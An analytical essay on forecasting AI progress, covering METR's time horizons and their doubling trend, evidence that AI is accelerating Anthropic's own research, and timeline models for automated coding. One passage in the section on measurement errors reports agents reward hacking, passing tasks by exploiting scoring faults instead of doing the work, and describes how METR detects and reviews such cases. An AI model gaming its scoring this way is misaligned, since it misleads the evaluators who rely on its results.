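How fast agents improve also affects when the first transformative one will arrive. The best-known measure of their progress is the time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) started from the observation that agents often had the skill for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. If so, longer tasks should be harder for them. METR found that the time a task took human experts did strongly predict whether a model would succeed at it. It calculates a time horizon in four steps:

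1. METR pays skilled people to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the length is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If METR has no reliable times for a task, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
2. An agent attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and METR records each attempt as a success or a failure.
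3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function, which can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

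For Claude Opus 4.6, h was about 12 hours, and METR's figures imply that β was about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts the agent will succeed 82% of the time on one-hour tasks and 30% on 48-hour tasks. Because the curve is shallow, the agent's 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. It also doesn't mean that the agent has an even chance on every 12-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

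### From minutes to a working week

METR's original data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and found the same rate for the whole period. The horizon doubled faster among recent models, every 131 days for those released since 2023 and every 89 days for those released since 2024.

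| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The first four figures date from January 2026. In March, METR fixed a curve-fitting mistake that had made the curves slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and the figure for Opus 4.6 includes it.

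A projected horizon doubles once per doubling time. Nine months, or about 270 days, contain roughly three doubling times of 89 days, so a 12-hour horizon would become about 98 hours. The table applies each of METR's doubling times to Opus 4.6's horizon.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon after nine months | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6 times | 31 hours | 4 working weeks |
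| 131 days | 6.9 times | 50 hours | 14 working weeks |
| 89 days | 17 times | 98 hours | 1.8 working years |

The choice of doubling time matters far more over two years than over nine months. An error in the starting figure matters less. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours, each projection would be late by one doubling time, or three to seven months.

By the spring of 2026, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. It estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR gave no figures for some later models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. It said that its capacity is limited, each measurement takes at least one to two weeks, and it publishes only estimates it is confident in.

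METR also had few harder tasks to use when it examined newer models for Anthropic. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. METR could not set an upper limit on the model's ability, though it judged the advance roughly in line with the trend. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks.

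METR published new measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

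Starting from 12 hours, that doubling time would have given about 68 hours after nine months, well over a 40-hour week. One possible reason is that Opus 4.6's horizon was actually shorter than 12 hours. When METR left out the tasks whose text is public, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would have grown to about 41 hours at the same rate. The close match is partly luck, because the November tests used different tasks and GPT-6 Astra was not released exactly nine months after Opus 4.6.

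### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

Cotra, who had joined METR by then, made her forecast on 14 January 2026, when the best model measured so far, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, in case the recent speed-up was real. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40.

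Opus 4.6 came out in February with a time horizon of about 12 hours. One more doubling in the remaining ten months of the year would reach Cotra's median forecast, and even the slowest of METR's trends doubled every seven months. On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already looked much too conservative.

She did not take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The results on individual tasks impressed her more. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A person working alone would have needed weeks or months for such jobs, although these two came with unusually precise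 specifications.

Cotra's new guess was a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026. The November figure of about a working week is well above her January median but well below the new guess, so she may have overcorrected. The new tasks make an exact comparison impossible, and METR may yet find longer horizons for models released late in the year.

### Errors in the level

Some criticisms of METR's time horizons are about whether an agent's true horizon is longer or shorter than METR's estimate. Others are about how fast the horizon grows, or how relevant it is to work outside METR's tests.

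In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. When METR compared such estimates with measured times on other tasks, about 80% were within a factor of four. A task that METR estimates at 16 hours could therefore easily take a person between four and 64 hours.

These errors don't cancel out, because the tasks with the longest estimates are more likely to be ones whose length METR has overestimated, and the best models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks. A rough correction for this reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven and a half, though METR considered that figure very uncertain.

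The choice of curve also affects the calculated horizon. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a few failures on very easy tasks can make it shallower everywhere, which lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Other reasonable curves reduced recent horizons by up to 35%, which is still within METR's wide confidence intervals.

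However, METR's average leaves out people who attempted a task and failed, so some tasks are probably harder than their recorded times suggest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raised models' horizons by 28–47%.

Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting a fault in the scoring instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses AI models and keyword searches to find possible cases, and several people then review the suspicious ones and change scores where necessary. Because there are few long tasks, these decisions can change the results a lot. If an agent passes ten of 14 tasks that are all about 16 hours long, its success rate at that length is 71%, but it falls to 50% if reviewers reject three of the passes. Applying the same rule to every model would mainly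 change the level of the measured trend. But if newer models cheat more often and reviewers miss some cases, the trend will also be too steep.

Most of these adjustments would change a horizon by a factor of about two or less. At the present pace, horizons double in about three and a half months, so errors in the horizon's level have little effect on a forecast that spans several years.

### Is the slope real, and can it last?

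ErnestScribbler also recalculated the doubling time under several assumptions about human times, and it never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense, because if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the errors differed between short and long tasks. For example, if METR's most capable contractors did the hardest tasks, those tasks would seem shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the true growth would be faster than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

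The choice of tasks has already changed the measured rate of improvement. When METR expanded its original set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The expanded set lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

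METR's short tasks could make the recent speed-up look larger than it was. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models with a more flexible curve. They found that tasks of 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of two minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

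METR estimated that GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a horizon of about five minutes, so part of the growth since 2024 came from models crossing this easy stretch. But growth stayed fast afterwards. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of one hour in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 5 hours 20 minutes nine months later. That is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Two models are limited evidence, but METR's November figure for the doubling time, 3.6 months, is almost the same.

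Training on tasks like those in METR's test could also make measured horizons grow faster than agents' general ability. *How to game the METR plot* points out that just 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that most affected the horizons of leading models. Most of these were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning tasks, which companies already had reasons to train models on. An agent that learned to solve one or two more of the 14 could gain a much longer horizon without getting better at anything else.

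A more important objection is that the recent pace came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning that cannot continue for long. When reinforcement learning is a tiny share of training, a company can increase it tenfold while adding little to its total computation. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computation and reinforcement learning uses one. Increasing reinforcement learning to ten units raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. The next tenfold increase nearly doubles the total, to 200 units, and the one after that raises the total more than fivefold, to 1,100. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's whole supply of chips.

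If this explains the speed-up, doubling times should return to about seven months, though agents would keep the abilities they had already gained. Suppose the horizon is 40 hours in November 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is then 5.6 doublings away. Agents would reach it in about 20 months, in mid-2028, if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in about 40 months, in early 2030, if each took seven.

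The evidence for this argument is mixed. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had seen a reasonable case for very fast progress that year if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning, with horizons perhaps reaching eight hours by August. Companies did expand it, but there were no very large jumps. He estimated that horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024. This suggests that a lot of extra reinforcement learning sped up progress only moderately, though progress might have been slower without it.

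People who made the argument in early 2026 expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. METR's November figure shows no sign of one, but it could still come in 2027. The argument is the most serious objection to extending the trend by several years, because it gives a specific reason for the slope to change.

Cotra described a reason the slope might get steeper instead. A team can usefully divide most projects that would take one person a year, though not a one-hour debugging job. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some might manage a large project by splitting it into pieces for others. The horizon could then rise very quickly from weeks to years. Cotra doubted this would work fully, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. The approach has worked for computer-checked proofs, such as that of Fermat's Last Theorem.

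### Other kinds of work

Even if METR's estimates of the level and slope are right for its own tasks, they may be a poor guide to the rest of the economy. METR's contractors start without any background knowledge of a task, like new employees, and someone who already knows the project would often finish much sooner. The tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running tests.

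A note listed in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that many AI-written changes that pass the tests in SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, are not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. Even a fairly modest rejection rate could shorten an agent's time horizon a great deal. If maintainers rejected 30% of passing work at every task length, an agent would need to pass the tests about 71% of the time to have half its work accepted. On Opus 4.6's curve, that would reduce the horizon from 12 hours to 2.6. If the rejection rate stayed the same for later models, their horizons would also be shorter but would still double just as often.

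For some work, task length may be a poor measure of difficulty. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tested agents that operate ordinary computer programs. Of the tasks people found hard, 76% were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks people found easy. Even in short tasks, agents still had trouble understanding what was on the screen and interacting with it. METR has found similar exponential growth in several fields outside software, but with very different time horizons, so a single number cannot describe an agent's ability in all of them.

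Tasks that require judgement cast more doubt on the trend's relevance. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

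In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), the commentator Ramez Naam compared METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies. He used a general capabilities index to estimate each model's horizon on METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, these estimates were 33 times the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times the horizon for real work at Google.

If horizons on real work were shorter but grew at the same rate, even a 33-fold gap would put real work only about five doublings behind, or 18 months at the present pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend would predict. If growth on real work is slower, the delay will lengthen every year. Four months is a short period for judging a growth rate, but evidence of this kind could show that the METR trend is a poor guide to real work. Companies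 could settle much of the question by publishing more of this data.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate may exaggerate the gap because, as he discusses, some of the tasks researchers give agents may be impossible. If 15% were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. The gap is smaller at a success rate of about 50%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If the horizon for this work is about three hours, or one-thirteenth of a working week, it is a little over a year behind METR's tests at the present pace of improvement.

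## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

OpenAI gives its agents research tasks that are part of building better agents. The more of this work agents can do, the sooner their successors should arrive, and those successors should be able to do even more of it. If this loop is strong, extending past trends will underestimate progress.

### The loop and what works against it

Suppose the first doubling of an AI's ability takes its developers 12 months. They find the easy improvements first, so each doubling takes 50% more research than the one before. Without help from AI, the second doubling takes 18 months. If each doubling of ability also doubles the speed of research, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven, so progress accelerates. But if each doubling speeds up research by only 20%, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19. In this last case AI is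 speeding up its own development, because the second doubling takes 15 months instead of 18, but progress still slows down because each doubling takes longer than the one before.

These numbers are invented, but in many fields each improvement does take more research effort than the last, a pattern economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. Limited computing power also slows the loop, because researchers test most of their ideas with training runs, and faster programming does not shorten those runs.

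### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from a single company. METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

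The main public evidence that AI is speeding up its own development is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the 1.9 figure. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, it got figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

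Unreleased models strengthened the case that the change was lasting. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. However, a smaller change of pace would also fit. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one matched the data quite well.

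METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it was very unsure. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI.

Readers cannot check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would most need to judge how strong the feedback loop is.

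The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement. METR took no payment and kept control of its conclusions, but it depends on companies for access and did not test the unreleased models itself. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. This gave Anthropic a commercial reason to welcome a finding that it was speeding up.

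But Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that the speed-up from AI was large but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

The factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest pace they sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that models from mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) read METR's assessment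 as evidence that the company had crossed the main threshold. Cotra works at METR, but she did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

### From twice the progress to ten times the work

Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have increased the work that researchers get done by much more than that. This increase is called uplift, the factor by which AI help multiplies the work a person gets done. Her calculation has three steps:

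1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computation. If AI has sped up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the necessary factor at 2.5 to 3. She then widens the range to 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that AI has increased only the labour. The speed of algorithmic progress then rises with the square root of labour, so a factor of 2 to 3 requires an uplift of 4 to 9.
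3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the company still hires people at about the old rate. AI therefore has to contribute more and more just to keep up the faster pace. After several months of this, Cotra guesses that the uplift has to be about 10.

The second step uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics. Here the function is R = L^½ × C^½, where R is the speed of algorithmic progress, L is labour and C is the computing power for experiments. If L quadruples and C stays the same, R doubles.

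To put numbers on the third step, suppose a company used to need 50% more research input each year to keep up its old pace. After six months at twice that pace, it has used up an extra six months' worth of ideas, so it needs about 22% more input than its normal growth provides. If labour has to make up the whole difference, the necessary uplift rises by half under the square-root rule (1.22² ≈ 1.5), and Cotra's range of 4 to 9 becomes 6 to 13.5.

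Cotra compares an uplift of 10 to living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from having ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a similar definition. At an uplift of four, a company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, without tiring.

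Small changes in the estimated pace make a large difference to the uplift because the second step squares the result of the first. The table shows the results of the first two steps for several of METR's figures. These results assume that half of progress used to come from algorithms and that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

| Overall pace | Pace with AI's part of the increase only | Speed of algorithmic progress | Uplift needed |
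|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 | 1.32 | 1.64 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 6 |
| 2.8 | 2.44 | 3.88 | 15 |

If the third step adds another 50%, METR's main estimate gives an uplift of about 9, close to Cotra's 10. The estimate that includes all developers gives only about 4.

The assumption that labour and computing power matter equally is also a guess. Greenblatt has suggested weighting labour at 0.55 instead of 0.5, which would lower the 6 in the table to about 5. A weight of 0.4 would raise it to about 9. Cotra calls her result very uncertain, so comparing it with more direct evidence is better than relying on the formula.

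### What staff report and how much code they ship

In informal polls on Anthropic's chat system in October, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a figure close to Cotra's. Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence.

METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In early 2025 it ran a trial that randomly assigned open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and some without. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They had less experience with AI than Anthropic's staff have now, but the trial showed that people can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

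The trial has since become hard to repeat. In February 2026, METR reported new data on how AI speeds up developers. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, explains that developers wanted to use AI so much that METR could not run a randomised trial to measure the effect. If people refuse to do tasks without AI when it would help a lot, the trial loses the tasks with the largest gains and underestimates the benefit. Engineers and researchers who answered a METR survey estimated their own uplift from AI at around a factor of two, but that is another self-report.

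Anthropic's earlier surveys gave lower figures than the October polls. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers' median estimate of their uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 was 2 in February 2026. The average estimate for Mythos Preview, soon afterwards, was 4. METR (2026) found in May that a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. Greenblatt thought the true uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.6. If staff exaggerated by the same factor in October, their figure of 12 would mean an uplift of about 5.

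The amount of code people write can be measured without relying on their impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Kwa estimated the uplift to research from producing eight times as much code. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code and that AI had not sped up the rest of their work. In a Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift is then the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

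He also checked whether the result depends on how well code can replace other work. If code cannot replace other work at all, extra code is useless without more of the other work. Even if AI wrote the code instantly and researchers spent all their time on the other work, they could at most double both, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all their time on code, and a smaller speed-up in coding is enough to produce the eightfold increase. Across a wide range of intermediate cases, the uplift stays between about 2.75 and 2.9.

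The quality of the code is a bigger problem. In METR's early trial, developers wrote code that was an estimated 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is longer by the central estimate of 1.83 times, the true increase is only about 4.4 times, and Kwa's more detailed model then gives an uplift of about two. People also use AI to write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as a program that diagrams all the tasks in a project. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, though he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

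Kwa's figure of 2.8 is much lower than Cotra's 10, but it covers the second quarter of 2026, not October, and includes only AI's help with code. Anthropic's code per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. By Kwa's simple formula, the uplift grew by a factor of about 1.8 in that half-year. At the same rate, it would reach about 5 by the end of 2026.

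An uplift of about 5 therefore fits the evidence somewhat better than 10 or 12. It is close to the 6 in the table, to the October polls after Greenblatt's discount and to this extension of Kwa's estimate. Their agreement is only modest support, because the formulas behind them share assumptions. Even an uplift of 5 would make progress about 1.6 times as fast, if algorithms used to account for half of that progress.

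### Who chooses the experiments

All of these calculations model AI as extra labour. An AI that chose better experiments would also let researchers learn more from the same scarce computing power. Suppose a research team has enough computing power for ten training runs a month and learns something useful from two of them. If an AI chose runs so that four of the ten were useful, the team would learn twice as much without more chips or faster programming.

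If a whole company gained as much, 10,000 chips would produce as much knowledge as 20,000 did before. In Cotra's formula, doubling the computing power has the same effect as doubling the labour, so an uplift of 3 would then produce the same progress as the uplift of 6 in the table. That would make the evidence of rapid progress easier to reconcile with sceptical estimates of how much faster people work.

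Anthropic probably doesn't get a benefit that large yet. According to Kwa, the company wrote in April 2026 that AI was mainly speeding up engineering work, not research judgement. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life".

AI can also increase the demand for computing power. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but now they try far more ideas. If the extra ideas are worse on average, they will take chips away from better ones, so the ability to choose good ideas matters more as programming gets faster.

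### Other explanations for the faster pace

An unusually large training run can make progress look faster for a while. In the spring, Todd noted that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested it was about five times larger. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argued that if computing power explained the jump, later models might return to a slower pace, but they had not done so by October. METR, which saw the data on training, was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration.

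Hiring is a weak explanation for a change this large, although one researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. If half of progress comes from algorithms, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. By the square-root rule, that would take nine times as many researchers. If hiring were the cause, progress should also slow down whenever hiring does.

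New training methods are a more serious rival explanation. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do much less of the research than it does now. The pace of progress can therefore almost double without much help from AI. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models.

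METR's comparison period began at about the same time as that earlier change, so the acceleration it measured was a further one. But another improvement in training could have caused part of this new acceleration. In that case, progress should slow as developers use up the method's easy gains. *METR Time Horizons* expected this to happen with reinforcement learning in 2026 or 2027.

Some of the apparent acceleration could also come from how progress is measured. METR gave two possible reasons why the figure is only 1.4 with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. In the second case, Anthropic's own scores would be the better guide. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the opposite possibility, that Anthropic tunes its models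 more heavily to its own internal benchmarks. If so, its models should improve faster on those benchmarks than on outsiders' private tests or at real work.

Anthropic may also have been catching up after a slow period. That would explain its fast progress only until it reached the front, which it had done by October. If its pace in 2027 is still about twice the old rate, catching up will not explain it.

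If AI is the main cause, the pace should keep rising as staff get better models, even if hiring and training computation grow no faster than before. Other companies have similar models, so they should speed up too. The figure of 1.4 for all developers should then rise, though this would not necessarily widen any company's lead.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

AI can double the pace of progress once without making it faster and faster. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separated the two by dividing the loop into three stages and asking how strong each would be if the supply of computing power stayed fixed:

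- Better AI provides more research labour. Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he had believed, because a moderate improvement in Anthropic's models produced a large increase in labour.
- More labour increases the total research effort. He thinks this is somewhat stronger than he had believed, though a shortage of computing power could still limit it.
- More research effort produces better AI. He raised his estimate of this only a little.

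Economists have been most sceptical of the second stage. On a strict view of bottlenecks, extra labour is almost useless unless computing power grows faster too. Davidson argues that METR's result rules this out, because the pace of progress roughly doubled while the growth of computing power did not speed up. His argument holds only if METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration. Even then, a bottleneck might appear later, when there is too much labour for the available computing power.

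Davidson also suggested that some algorithms may show their value only in very large models. AI researchers could then think of thousands of improvements and still have to wait for bigger training runs to learn which ones work. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is some evidence against an early limit, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

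Suppose again that each doubling of ability takes 50% more research than the last. For the next doubling to come sooner, research has to become more than 1.5 times as fast. Under the square-root rule, with fixed computing power, the first stage then has to multiply labour by more than 1.5² = 2.25 for each doubling of ability. If labour only doubles, research becomes 1.41 times as fast, and doublings that took 12 months will take 12.7 and then 13.5. A small difference in the strength of the first stage can therefore decide whether progress speeds up or slows down. The public figures for Anthropic are far too rough to show which is happening there.

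In practice, computing power is growing. Kwa wrote that it was tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year even if labour stays the same. Progress could therefore keep accelerating for several years even with a loop that could not sustain itself. If the growth in chips slowed, a self-sustaining loop would continue to speed up, while a weaker one would lose much of its momentum.

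Davidson concluded that it was still uncertain whether the feedback loop would compound, and that even if it didn't, fully automated AI research would make progress two to three times faster. Cotra took METR's result as much stronger evidence that acceleration would compound, and her simplest extrapolation gives very early dates.

The next year or two should better show whether computing power is becoming the limit. Under the square-root rule, if researchers' uplift rose from 6 to 24, the overall pace would rise from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 3 times. If uplift quadruples and the pace hardly changes, researchers are probably spending most of their extra time waiting for chips.

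## Forecast dates and the arguments for later ones

The date of transformative AI depends heavily on whether AI keeps speeding up its own development. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, has made the most detailed attempts to estimate dates from evidence about this. It mainly forecasts two milestones. The Automated Coder is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The Superhuman AI Researcher is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best humans without AI. Both milestones concern work inside AI companies and could be reached without any change in the wider economy.

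### From uplift to a date

To date the Automated Coder, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, recommend a simple model with three inputs. These are the uplift AI gives programmers now, how fast that uplift is growing, and how large it would be with an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the model subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially:

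u(t) − 1 = (u₀ − 1) × 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is the present uplift, d is the doubling time and t is the time from now. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who usually gives the group's earliest dates, put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20. So u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At five months each, that is 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028 for the Automated Coder.

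The table changes one of Kokotajlo's inputs at a time.

| Input changed | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

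The 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and the 4 is the average from an April survey of Anthropic's staff. The group's more complex model puts the Automated Coder at 32. That last change delays the date by only four months, so it matters much less than the other inputs.

The doubling time of 3.5 months also comes from Anthropic's surveys. Staff estimates of coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1 gives a twelvefold rise, from 0.25 to 3, or about 3.6 doublings of two months each. But Claude Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. If it had come out when the trend implied, each doubling would have taken about 3.5 months.

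Staff probably overestimate their uplift, but this would not change the doubling time if they always exaggerated u − 1 by the same factor. Kokotajlo's choice of five months, one of the most important numbers in the calculation, is a compromise between the survey answers and the impression of his colleagues Lifland and Greenblatt that growth was slower.

### The full model

The group's full model includes the feedback loop and the rising share of coding tasks that AI can do, so uplift doubles faster as the Automated Coder gets close. In August the group added the time companies need to train a new model before they benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

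The model also needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. The group used to rely on METR's time horizon for this, but nobody knows what horizon would be enough. In April, Kokotajlo reduced his requirement from three years to one, at an 80% success rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The August version can use uplift or revenue instead. Revenue at the leading company has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guess how much a company with an Automated Coder would earn, then use that relationship to estimate how capable the Automated Coder would have to be.

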